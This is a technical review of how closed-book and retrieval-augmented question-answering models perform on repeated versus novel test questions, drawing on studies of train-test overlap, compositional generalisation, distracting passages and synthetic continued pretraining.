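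*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports that 88.5% of BART's answers on WebQuestions also occur as training answers, although only 59.3% of the reference answers do. Of BART's 609 correct answers, 604 were training answers, and the other five combined words from training answers and from the question. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with much less overlap between training and test data, BART got 1.5% right without the paragraphs. Izacard and Grave report that FiD reached 56.7% on the open-domain version of SQuAD, so a system that can search can answer many of its questions.

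T5 does much better than the baselines, beating the dense one by 10 points on Natural Questions. About three quarters of that difference comes from new questions. T5 scores 22.2 against 7.0 when only the answer appears in the training data, and 9.4 against zero when neither the question nor the answer does. Stored question-answer pairs cannot account for this advantage unless T5 is much better than the baseline at finding useful ones. Better matching helps somewhat. In their work on PAQ, Lewis and colleagues searched the Natural Questions training set with a stronger retriever and got 27.9% of the development questions right, or 31.8% when a second model re-ranked the candidates. Even this system can return only training answers, so it could not match T5's score on the no-overlap subset.

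The baselines also show that repeated questions do little to test retrieval. On the repeated questions, the dense baseline ties with the full DPR system in Natural Questions and beats it by 1 point in TriviaQA and 5 points in WebQuestions, although it uses none of DPR's 21 million passages.

### Other differences between the systems

T5 and FiD differ in much more than access to documents, and some of these differences could affect the overlap gap.

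Model size probably doesn't explain FiD's lead on new questions, since T5-11B is about 14 times as large as FiD's reader. The gap in total score is even larger when the models are the same size. On Natural Questions, Roberts and colleagues report 27.0% for a T5 model with 220 million parameters and no documents, while Izacard and Grave report 48.2% for a reader of the same size with 100 passages. With 770 million parameters, the scores were 29.8% and 51.4%. This comparison covers only total scores because no subset scores are available for the smaller closed-book models.

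BART and RAG are a better pair to compare on the subsets, because RAG uses BART-large to generate its answers. The table gives RAG's score minus BART's.

| Dataset | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +3.1 | +24.7 | +24.0 |
| TriviaQA | +15.4 | +38.4 | +28.4 |
| WebQuestions | +9.5 | +25.1 | +19.5 |

On all three datasets, documents help much more with new questions than with repeated ones. This is the study's best evidence that the difference comes from retrieval. The comparison is imperfect because RAG also has a retriever trained on training questions, and different teams trained the two systems. The closed-book model was also small and stored very little knowledge, and documents would help a larger one less.

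T5 and FiD also differ in how much they were fine-tuned. Roberts and colleagues trained T5 on 10,000 batches of 196,608 tokens each, or about 22,000 tokens for each of the roughly 88,000 Natural Questions items they used. A question and its answer take up a few dozen tokens at most, so T5 must have been trained on every question dozens of times, even if padding filled most of each batch. Izacard and Grave trained FiD for 10,000 steps on 64 questions at a time, or about eight passes through the training set. Some of T5's advantage on repeated questions may therefore come from more repetition in training. The effect on new questions is less clear. Roberts and colleagues saw T5's development scores rise quickly and then level off, so the long training does not seem to have done much harm overall.

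Lewis and colleagues note that T5 also trained on the development questions, which gave it about 10% more data than the other systems. If any of those questions duplicated test questions but were not counted as overlap, they could only have helped T5 on the no-overlap subset. Its true gap on Natural Questions would then be slightly larger than 67.8 points. On WebQuestions, the extra data may have helped T5 tie with the retrieval systems.

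Exact-match scoring is a more serious problem for the comparison. A closed-book model has been trained on the answer to a repeated question, in wording the test accepts or something close to it. On a new question, it may give the right answer in different words and be marked wrong. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's rejected answers by hand, 40 were right. Nearly nine tenths of T5's rejected answers on Natural Questions are to new questions, so most of those 40 must have been too. If the same proportion of rejected answers were right in every subset, T5's real accuracy on no-overlap questions would be about 34% instead of 9.4%, and its overlap gap about 50 points instead of 68. The proportion could easily differ between subsets, and nobody could have checked this at the time because the overlap annotations did not yet exist. FiD's scores would also rise with more lenient marking,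 probably by less. T5's gap would probably still be large after such a correction, but its size depends a good deal on the marking.

The subsets also differ in difficulty. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, are less likely to be in the no-overlap subset, because they usually appear in the training set. Rare answers are probably harder for every system, but especially for closed-book models, which must have learned about an obscure person in pretraining, while a retrieval system needs only one good passage. T5 could therefore score badly on the no-overlap subset because it learned little about obscure subjects, even if it did not use memorised questions on the other subsets.

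The answer-overlap-only subset helps separate these explanations because all its answers appear in the training data. T5 scores 55 points lower on this subset than on repeated questions. That is about four fifths of its overlap gap, so unfamiliar answers can explain only a small part of the gap. FiD scores 23 points lower by the same comparison.

Paraphrases in the training data are not the only possible difference between the repeated questions and the rest. Questions that people ask in several wordings tend to be about popular subjects, and a language model has probably learned more about those in pretraining. T5 might therefore have done better on the repeated questions even without fine-tuning on their paraphrases. Re-scoring old answers cannot show how much better. Researchers would have to compare the same model on the same questions with and without the paraphrases in its training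 data.

Retrieval systems also have gaps of 37 to 60 points across the three datasets. The difficulty of the subsets probably explains some of this, but retrievers and readers also learn from the training questions. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) treats this as a problem when comparing retrievers, because only retrievers trained on question-answer pairs can memorise them. The paper therefore reports results on the no-overlap subsets as well as the full tests.

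Some closed-book models do well without any fine-tuning on these datasets. Izacard and Grave list scores for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was given a few example questions in its prompt. It got 29.9% on Natural Questions, more than BART and less than T5. On TriviaQA's official hidden test it got 71.2%, compared with 60.5% for T5, 68.0% for RAG and 80.1% for FiD. Duplicates in the fine-tuning data cannot explain GPT-3's scores, though some of the quiz questions may have appeared in its pretraining text.

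## Which kinds of new question each system gets wrong

The no-overlap subset contains questions whose answers never occur in the training set, but a question can be new in other ways. Liu and colleagues, including everyone who wrote the overlap study, separated test questions that combine familiar parts in a new way from those about a person, place or thing that no training question mentions. They posted the study in 2021 and published it in July 2022 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

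### How they sorted the questions

The idea comes from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), which treats each example as a compound of smaller atoms and tests models on new compounds of atoms they have already met. Liu and colleagues used four kinds of atom:

- the question word, such as "who"
- the verb
- entities, meaning names that have a Wikipedia page
- other arguments, meaning any remaining phrase that matters to the question

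Software splits the question "Who is the main character in Green Eggs and Ham?" into the question word "who", the verb "is", the entity "Green Eggs and Ham" and the other argument "main character". A semantic role labeller finds the verb and the phrases that depend on it, and an entity linker matches names to Wikipedia pages.

Let S(q) be the set of atoms in a test question q, and C the set of all atoms in the training questions. The three categories are:

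- Overlap: a single training question q′ contains all the atoms of q, so S(q) ⊆ S(q′).
- New combination: several training questions together contain all the atoms of q, but none of them does so alone. In symbols, S(q) ⊆ S(q′₁) ∪ … ∪ S(q′ₖ), while S(q) ⊄ S(q′ᵢ) for every i.
- New entity: q has an atom s that no training question contains, so s ∈ S(q) but s ∉ C. Liu and colleagues apply this only to entities.

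The table gives an example of each from Natural Questions, with a similar training question.

| Category | Test question | Training question |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | who got the first nobel prize in physics | The same question with "won" in place of "got" |
| New combination | when is the next scandal episode coming out | The same question about another series, *Fairy Tail* |
| New entity | who wrote the song the glory of love | A question about the singer of "Guilty of Love in the First Degree" |

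The training data includes questions about the television series *Scandal* and about when the next episode of another series comes out, but none about when the next episode of *Scandal* comes out. The song "The Glory of Love" doesn't appear in the training data.

The first example does not strictly meet the definition of overlap, because "got" and "won" are different atoms. The search for repeats used looser criteria. It paired a test question with a training question if they had the same entities and similar enough wording, and if the training answer was the same as the test answer or formed part of it.

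*Beyond I.I.D* (2020) had already proposed a similar division for questions answered from structured databases, but based it only on the types of entity and relation in a question, not on specific names. Under that scheme, a question about where an unfamiliar person was born does not count as new if the training data has other birthplace questions. Liu and colleagues would classify it as a question with a new entity.

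### Checking the categories by hand

The software makes mistakes. For example, the entity linker failed to recognise the song title "Every Light in the House Is On". Four expert annotators therefore compared each candidate with similar training questions.

Two questions counted as overlapping only if they were paraphrases. A question about the last time the Patriots played the Eagles did not match one about the last time the Eagles won the Super Bowl. Pairs that take outside knowledge to connect did not count either, such as a question asking who played Mark in *The Rifleman* and one asking who played the boy.

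A question counted as a new combination only if no training question was a paraphrase of it. "What is the corporate tax rate in great britain" did not count because the training data has "what is the rate of corporation tax in uk". A question counted as having a new entity only if it named a real entity that was absent from the training data. A question about the song "Too Much Time on My Hands" did not count because the song appears in a training question as "I've Got Too Much Time on My Hands".

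Natural Questions has 837 overlap questions, 1,105 new combinations and 597 new-entity questions, which together make up 70% of its test set. Each category in the other two datasets has between 456 and 640 questions, and the TriviaQA categories come from a random sample of 2,000 questions.

Some of the unclassified 30% are probably repeats. The original overlap study's repeat rate of 32.5% implies about 1,170 repeated questions in the full Natural Questions test, over 300 more than Liu and colleagues identified. T5's published scores also imply that it got about 35% of the unclassified questions right, twice its accuracy on new combinations.

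### Closed-book and retrieval systems find different questions hard

Liu and colleagues tested the five systems from the overlap study, using a slightly stronger version of FiD, as well as RePAQ, which searches a store of generated question-answer pairs. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| System | Total | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
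| RePAQ | 47.3 | 78.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART-large | 26.5 | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

T5 and BART do worst on new entities. FiD, RAG and DPR, the three systems that read passages, do worst on new combinations. For each of these five systems, the difference between the two categories is at least 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. RePAQ's difference is only about one standard error.

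The reversal probably occurs because obscure names are hard for a closed-book model to remember but easy for a search system to look up. A closed-book model can answer a question about a new entity only if it learned about that entity in pretraining. A name that never appears in 79,000 Google questions is probably less well known than one that does, so the pretraining text probably contains less about it. A search system can use a rare name to narrow its search to a few passages, most of them relevant. New combinations tend to involve better-known names, which appear in many passages, only a few of which contain the fact needed.

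In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) found something similar. They graded 14,837 questions by how often Wikipedia mentions the entity and how often it mentions the entity together with the relation being asked about. Retrieval was least reliable for common entities with rarely mentioned relations, where fewer than 60% of the top-ranked passages contained the answer. On those questions, large language models without documents did about as well as keyword search, or better. This supports Liu and colleagues' finding indirectly, because Maekawa and colleagues counted mentions in Wikipedia, while Liu and colleagues counted mentions in training questions.

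T5 often answered new questions with answers it had seen in fine-tuning. These made up 63.2% of its outputs on new combinations and 53.3% on new entities. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that closed-book models take answers from similar-looking training questions. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the correct answer to a new question is often a training answer too. The rates in the original overlap study imply that this is true of about 46% of the questions in Natural Questions that aren't repeats. T5's rates are higher than that in both categories, but the gap is much smaller than the one between BART's rate on WebQuestions and the corresponding figure for that dataset.

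Most of the questions with new combinations require only one fact, such as the date of the next *Scandal* episode, and T5 may not have stored that fact. Its low score on these questions therefore doesn't show that it cannot combine facts.

Questions that require two facts are harder. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models could answer 97% of questions about a single fact, such as a person's birthday, but only about 1% of questions that combined two, such as when a person's closest friend was born. Adding training text that combined such facts for some of the people raised the score on new two-fact questions about them to as much as 76%, but the score for everyone else stayed at 1% or 2%.

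Large commercial models do better than this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, answering without writing out any reasoning, got 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions right. One example question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death.

### Finding the passage and using it

Retrieval also works better on repeated questions. The first two rows below show how often DPR's retriever found a passage containing the answer to a Natural Questions question. The last row is FiD's score divided by the share of questions with such a passage in the top 100, calculated from the published figures.

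| | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in top 20 passages (%) | 89.5 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Answer in top 100 passages (%) | 92.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| FiD's score (%) | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| FiD's score relative to the top-100 rate (%) | 86 | 49 | 57 |

The retriever does about 14 points better on repeated questions, which is consistent with its training, where each question was pulled towards a passage containing its answer. But the retriever does almost equally well on the two kinds of new question, so this measure of retrieval cannot explain why FiD does worse on new combinations.

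Most of FiD's loss on new combinations comes after retrieval. The retrieved passages contain the answer to about twice as many of these questions as FiD answers correctly. FiD scores 39 points lower on new combinations than on repeats. If the retriever found answers to new combinations as often as it does for repeats, and FiD used them at the same rate as now, its score on new combinations would rise by only about 5 points.

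Retrieval still causes some of the errors, because a passage can contain the answer without supporting it. One new-combination question is who played Mary in *Christmas with the Kranks*. One retrieved passage says that Felicity Huffman, the correct answer, was in the film, and another says the same of Julie Gonzalo. None of the passages mentions both Mary and the film, so they gave FiD no basis for choosing between the two actors, and it answered Gonzalo. Passages retrieved for questions about new entities more often cover everything in the question. For a question about who played the detective in *Little Boy Blue*, for example, the retrieved text names the drama, the role and the actor.

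The good results on new entities also depend on the type of question. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) tested DPR on simple questions generated from a database, many of them about obscure people. DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer for 49.7% of these questions, compared with 72.0% for BM25 keyword search. On "Where was [name] born?", DPR scored 25.4% and BM25 scored 75.3%. After fine-tuning on birthplace questions about other people, DPR reached 73.9%.

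A dense retriever can therefore handle an unfamiliar name if it was trained on that type of question. The new-entity questions in Natural Questions come from the same set of Google searches as the training questions, so many of them are of types that appear in the training data.

### Common question patterns and common names

To measure how familiar a type of question is, Liu and colleagues replaced the names in each question with a placeholder and reduced the other words to their stems, so that many questions shared a pattern such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]". They looked only at questions for which the retriever had found a passage with the answer, to study the reader separately.

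FiD was more accurate on patterns that were more common in the training data. Liu and colleagues estimate that its overall performance would improve by about 11% if it did equally well on all patterns. Pattern frequency doesn't explain why FiD did better on repeated questions, because the three categories have a similar mix of common and rare patterns. FiD also did better on new entities than on new combinations, mainly when the pattern was common.

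Among new combinations, FiD's accuracy fell as the most common entity in the question became more frequent in the training data. This is surprising, since language models usually find rare entities harder. Liu and colleagues read the questions with the most common entities and found that most were about countries.

One question asks how many farmers there are in the USA. The correct answer is 3.2 million, from a passage containing "There were 3.2 million farmers", but FiD answered 2.2 million, from a passage containing "There were 2.2 million farms". Both passages come from the Wikipedia article on agriculture in the United States, and nearly all the other retrieved passages were also on topic. For a question about a less common subject, the retriever would return fewer figures that could be confused with the answer.

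Some of these errors are faults in the test. When asked for the average salary of a US congressman, with no year specified, FiD gave the 2008 figure of $169,300, but the reference answer is the 2012 figure of $174,000. Using annotations from *AmbigQA* (2020), Liu and colleagues found that half of the development questions that mention the US are ambiguous. They estimate that accuracy would rise by about 4 points if FiD did as well on new combinations with common entities as on those with uncommon ones, but part of that gain would have to come from better questions rather than a better reader.

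Experiments with newer models confirm that passages like the one about farms do harm. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to attempt an answer from a passage that did not contain one. When they put a highly distracting passage next to the correct one for questions from Natural Questions, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 81.1% to 75.2%. The irrelevant passages that retrievers ranked highest also tended to be the most distracting, so a stronger retriever can make this problem worse.

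Even a few such passages can do much of the damage. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, explain this by how a language model divides its attention. In their simplified model, the share that goes to the correct passage is

1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

where p is the proportion of distracting passages that are closely on topic, a and b are the attention that off-topic and on-topic passages would draw if they filled all the available space, and c covers the remaining text. On-topic passages resemble the correct one, so b is much larger than a. If b is 55 times a and both are large, raising p from zero to 10% removes 84% of the attention on the correct passage. Raising it from 10% to 100% removes only another 14% of the original amount. In one test on Natural Questions, with about 128,000 tokens of context, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of on-topic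 distractors.

Current search systems can still be misled by conflicting information after they have found the evidence they need. This was the most common reason GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts. GPT-5.4 had the best score, 70.1% with web search, compared with 48.6% without it. In a controlled version of the test, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the correct evidence, 64.6% with outdated pages added, and 55.6% with a mixture of outdated pages and pages answering a slightly different question.

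### How much documents help with each kind of question

RAG and BART-large again make the best comparison. The table gives RAG's score minus BART's.

| Dataset | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −0.6 | +24.5 | +34.3 |
| TriviaQA | +8.7 | +36.2 | +37.7 |
| WebQuestions | +10.2 | +20.1 | +23.1 |

Retrieved documents help most with questions about new entities and somewhat less with new combinations. On Natural Questions, they make no difference on repeated questions. The 10-point difference between the two kinds of new question on that dataset is too large to be due to chance, but the differences on the other two datasets could be. On TriviaQA, FiD and DPR still show the pattern. FiD scored 58.1% on new combinations and 66.2% on new entities, while BART scored 11.4% and 10.1%.

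WebQuestions is the only dataset where a closed-book model led on new combinations. T5's 2-point lead over RAG is only ten questions out of 512, so the two are effectively tied. Questions in WebQuestions usually name a single, well-known entity, and a new combination asks something else about it, such as where Theodore Roosevelt was buried. T5 could easily have learned facts like these in pretraining.

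A system could use these differences to decide when to search. Maekawa and colleagues had models answer from memory by default and consult documents only for questions selected by how often Wikipedia mentions the entity and the relation. This improved accuracy by up to 10.1%.

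## Experiments that change what a system stores or looks up

Sorting test answers into subsets shows where each system fails, but not why. An experiment can help find the cause by changing one thing, such as the facts a model trains on or the passages it reads, and asking the same questions again.

### The same question-answer pairs, memorised or searched

Lewis and colleagues came close to such an experiment with PAQ, a set of 65 million generated question-answer pairs. Their RePAQ system searches these pairs at test time. They also trained a closed-book BART-large model on the same pairs, and it answered from its parameters alone.

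The pairs came from four models working in sequence:

1. One model picked the 10 million Wikipedia passages that people seemed most likely to ask about.
2. Another marked likely answers in each passage.
3. A question generator wrote questions for each answer.
4. A version of FiD, with only the question as input, searched Wikipedia for an answer. If it disagreed with the original answer, Lewis and colleagues dropped the pair.

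Only 23% of the 279 million questions passed the last filtering step. Filtering raised RePAQ's score on the Natural Questions development set from 30.6% with one batch of 58 million unfiltered questions to 44.3% with the 14 million of them that passed.

The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| System | Total | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap | Overlap gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
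| BART, trained on Natural Questions | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 66.8 |
| BART, trained on Natural Questions and PAQ | 28.2 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 | 43.4 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on Natural Questions alone | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 | 62.3 |
| RePAQ, retriever only | 41.7 | 65.4 | 31.7 | 21.4 | 44.0 |
| RePAQ with a second model to re-rank matches | 47.3 | 73.5 | 39.7 | 26.0 | 47.5 |

Training on PAQ raised BART's score on no-overlap questions from 0.8% to 9.4%, matching the much larger T5-11B. BART's near-zero score in the overlap study was therefore partly due to its training data.

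RePAQ got 26.0% of the no-overlap questions right using the same question-answer pairs, and 21.4% without the re-ranking model. On repeated questions, the retriever alone did slightly worse than BART did after its final fine-tuning. No other study comes closer to holding the knowledge fixed while changing how the system accesses it. The comparison is imperfect because RePAQ uses different networks, which learned from Natural Questions how to pick a stored question.

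These no-overlap questions are new only relative to the Natural Questions training set. PAQ contains 9% of the test questions word for word, and when RePAQ is right, the pair it found is a paraphrase of the test question 89% of the time. RePAQ's score suggests that PAQ holds a usable pair for about a quarter of the no-overlap questions. Even after 70 passes through PAQ, BART answered fewer than one in ten of them. It answers about two thirds of the questions that have a paraphrase among the 79,000 Natural Questions training pairs. Having a paraphrase in the training data helps less when the model has 65 million other pairs to learn, and BART-large has only about six parameters for each pair.

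The final fine-tuning on Natural Questions alone raised BART's total score by 4.5 points. The whole gain came from repeated questions, where its score rose by 17 points. Its scores on the other two subsets fell by about 2 points each, and chance could explain part of those falls. Someone who saw only the total would think the model had improved at answering questions in general.

This step also increased the overlap gap from 43 to 62 points. Before it, BART's gap was slightly smaller than RePAQ's. A closed-book model therefore need not have a very large gap, since the same network can have a much smaller one if its training covers more than a narrow set of questions. BART was still not a good system at that stage, because it got about half of the repeated questions right and very few of the others.

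### Passages that BART could recite but not use

PAQ presents facts as questions and answers, but a language model learns most facts from ordinary text. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang tested whether BART-large could answer questions about text it had trained on. They used SQuAD, in which every question has a matching Wikipedia passage and only about 1% of test questions repeat a training question. The procedure imitates a school course:

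1. BART trained on a set of passages with 30% of the text hidden, learning to restore it.
2. The researchers hid the answers to the SQuAD questions in those passages and had BART fill them in. They counted an answer as recited only if BART also got the words after it right.
3. BART trained on questions about most of the passages.
4. It then answered questions about the remaining passages, which it had also read in the first step.

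The table shows the results in percent, and people marked the answers to questions. The fifth column shows the results for BART after it learned to write out the relevant passage before answering.

| Passages | Recited before question training | Questions right, no passage training | Questions right, with passage training | Questions right, passage written first | Recited after question training |
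|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 2.8 |
| 160 | 72.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| 547 | 66.3 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 2.4 |

After training on 547 passages, BART could recite two thirds of the answers but answered only 7% of the questions correctly, barely more than a BART that had never trained on the passages. The tests have only 10, 93 and 306 questions, so the 30% in the first row is three correct answers. In the other two rows, the difference between reciting and answering is still far too large to be chance.

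The question training seems to have both damaged what BART had stored and left it unable to connect some questions with the right passage. BART's ability to recite passages collapsed after this training, but it still retained some of the text. When Wang and colleagues added markers to show whether an input was a passage or a question, BART could still recite 51% of the answers from 160 passages after question training, compared with 11% without the markers. Having BART write out the passage before answering raised the number of correct answers on that test from 6 to 19 out of 93, still without access to any document.

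BART also had trouble storing the text. Its recitation score fell from 87% with 20 passages to 34% with 1,094 and 4% with 6,020. At 4%, no method of questioning could have recovered much of the text.

After ordinary fine-tuning on questions, BART favoured answers from the training data on SQuAD, as it did on WebQuestions. These answers made up 39.8% of its outputs but only 24.0% of the reference answers, even though repeating them almost never helps on this test.

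### Random passages and swapped names

With a retrieval system, researchers can change the retrieved passages without changing the model. Liu and colleagues replaced some or all of the passages that FiD had retrieved for Natural Questions with random ones. In one version, they kept a single passage containing the correct answer.

| Passages given to FiD | Total | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
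|---|---|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| Half random | 53.2 | 78.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 |
| One with the answer, the rest random | 55.5 | 74.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| All random | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

FiD failed almost completely when every passage was random. Even on repeated questions, its score fell from 78.9% to 5.1%. FiD had trained on paraphrases of these questions, with their answers, and BART gets 76.3% of the same questions right with no passages at all. Either FiD never stored the pairs, because it could find the answers in its passages during training, or it stored them but learned to answer only from the passages it is given. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that FiD's correct answers depend on its passages, even for questions it could have memorised. The long-form system, by contrast, did about as well with random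 passages as with retrieved ones.

Giving FiD only one passage, which contained the answer, raised its scores on both kinds of new question by about 6 points. This fits the evidence that on-topic but wrong passages cause the reader model to make mistakes. Even then, FiD got more than half of the new combinations wrong. Its score on repeated questions fell by almost 5 points, perhaps because the retriever usually finds several good passages for them and FiD now had only one.

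Another possibility is that FiD gives the answer its passages mention most often. Liu and colleagues took 544 questions on which FiD's wrong answer appeared more often than the right one, and masked enough mentions to make the counts equal. FiD then answered only 44 correctly, so frequency explains few of its errors.

They also tested whether unfamiliar names are a problem for the reader. In 100 questions that each mention a single new entity, they replaced its name, in both the question and the passages, with one from the training data. FiD gave the same answer to 73 of them. Some of the other 27 answers changed because the software had replaced the wrong words. For example, it treated "So Come and Dance with Me Jai Ho" as the title of the song "Jai Ho". Three wrong answers became right. A new name therefore seems to be little trouble for a reader that already has a passage about it. The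 test does not cover the retriever, which still has to find that passage.

### Readers that remember old documents

In *Towards Better Generalization in Open-Domain Question Answering by Mitigating Context Memorization*, Zhang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2024) found that a reader does store useful information from its training documents, although FiD's failure on random passages might suggest otherwise. They trained Atlas-XL, a later retrieval system with about 3 billion parameters and a FiD-type reader, on Natural Questions with Wikipedia from 2017. They then switched its documents to Wikipedia from 2018, the year the dataset's answers come from.

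| Wikipedia in training | Wikipedia in the test | Atlas-XL | Atlas-XL with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 56.9 | 58.6 |
| 2017, then 2018 | 2018 | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| 2018 | 2018 | 62.2 | – |

Atlas did better with the 2018 documents than with the 2017 ones when it trained on them from the start. When it had trained on the 2017 documents, however, switching to the 2018 ones lowered its score by 2 points, and further training with the new documents recovered only part of the difference. This is a practical problem, because one of the main attractions of a retrieval system is that its documents can be replaced without retraining.

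To test whether the reader's memory was responsible, Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct 2018 passages and examined its remaining errors. Among the wrong answers from the reader trained on both versions, 76.3% matched text in the corresponding 2017 passages, compared with 30.2% for the reader trained only on 2018. The first reader was evidently repeating old text even when given the correct passages. However, it scored only 1.6 points below the second, compared with 2.7 points when each system did its own retrieval, so the retriever may account for part of the loss.

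Their remedy, Corpus-Invariant Tuning, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_QA + α Σ ( log p(c) − log p₀(c) )²

Here *c* is a retrieved document, p(c) is the probability the reader currently assigns to hidden parts of it, and p₀(c) is that probability before training. If the reader memorises the document, p(c) rises and so does the penalty. The weight α sets how much the penalty counts relative to answering the training questions correctly.

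After a switch to the 2018 documents, the penalty raised the score by about 2 points, with or without further training, and it did so without lowering the score on the original documents. It also raised the share of questions with an answer among the top ten passages from 79.7% to 85.2%, probably because training improves the retriever more when the reader cannot rely on memory. Setting α too high made the results worse again, so some of what the reader memorises must be useful. On TriviaQA, both the loss from old documents and the gain from the penalty were under a point.

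The Atlas and FiD results are compatible, although the two systems differ in size and training. Random passages give a reader nothing to connect with a question, while passages on the right subject can bring up facts it has stored, including outdated ones. RAG gave some correct answers when no passage contained the answer, which also suggests that it was using stored facts. A high score with retrieval therefore does not prove that a system took all of its answers from the passages.

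### Teaching a model a small set of documents

The closed-book results so far come from small models that learned badly from text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did much better at teaching Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the contents of 265 articles and short books (about 1.3 million tokens). Training the model on the documents themselves made it worse at answering questions about them. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) also notes that training on raw documents often produces shallow memorisation without effective recall, and uses reinforcement learning instead.

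Yang and Band's group blamed the lack of variety in the text. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write a new text about how each pair or group of three is related. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token in the originals. Training on them raised Llama's closed-book accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original Llama with retrieval scored 60.4%, so the extra training gave about 80% of the benefit of retrieval. Combining the two gave 62.6%. Training on simple paraphrases of the documents helped much less, and adding more of them soon brought smaller gains.

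EntiGraph's texts are not question-answer pairs, so the gain is unlikely to come from memorised questions. But the test is easier than Natural Questions in one respect, because each question has four possible answers to choose from, so guessing scores 25%. The retrieval baseline could also have scored higher. It found the right document for 99.6% of questions, so nearly all of its errors came after retrieval, and GPT-4 scored 86.1% when it could read the whole document.

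Yang and colleagues explain with a simple model how rewriting can help when it adds no new information. Suppose that a document states that A is related to B and that B is related to C. A model that memorises only what it reads will not learn how A is related to C, but a text generated about A and C can state it. After *t* generated texts, the share of all pairs that the model knows is approximately

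p + C · ( 1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − a_k)ᵗ )

where p is the share stated in the documents and C is the further share that can follow from chains of stated relations. Pairs differ in how soon a generated text will cover them. A proportion μ(k) of them has a chance a_k of being covered by any one text. The share grows quickly at first, then slowly, and finally levels off, because rewriting cannot supply a relation that does not follow from the documents. The curve fits the measured accuracy well. However, the model assumes that one reading is enough to store every stated relation, which the poor result from training on the original documents contradicts.

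By 2026 closed-book models could match retrieval on tests of this kind. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, combined generated documents with generated questions whose answers include a short explanation. They also generated each document around a particular question. They tested two models of about 8 billion parameters on the same 265 documents (QuALITY), on medical records (LongHealth) and on financial reports (FinanceBench).

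| Test | Model | Trained, no retrieval | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| QuALITY | Qwen | 70.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth | Llama | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| LongHealth | Qwen | 76.7 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 |

The closed-book models did better in five of the six comparisons, but only Llama's lead on QuALITY, which has 4,609 questions, is clearly too large to be chance. The other results are better described as about equal, since LongHealth has only 400 questions and FinanceBench 150. Some of the generated questions may also resemble test questions, as PAQ's do. Retrieval still added 1.5 to 9 points to every trained model.

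### A limit of storage or of teaching

T5 may have scored low on no-overlap questions because it had too few parameters to store the facts, or because its training did not store them in a usable form. The Llama results favour the second explanation for small document collections, since the same network learned almost nothing useful from the original documents but a great deal from rewritten ones, without any added parameters.

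Han and colleagues found more direct evidence that using facts is a separate skill from storing them. They trained Llama on generated documents about the QuALITY stories and added generated questions about medical records. Accuracy on questions about the stories improved, although the medical questions contained no facts about them. Adding questions about the stories helped more, so those questions must teach some facts as well. BART's results on SQuAD fit this account, since the model could recite many answers that it could not produce when asked.

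Model size still matters. According to curves that Han and colleagues fitted to their results, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 100 times as much generated text as original text to match retrieval on QuALITY, and one with 1.7 billion would need about 800 times as much. PAQ was probably too large for BART to store, whatever the training method.

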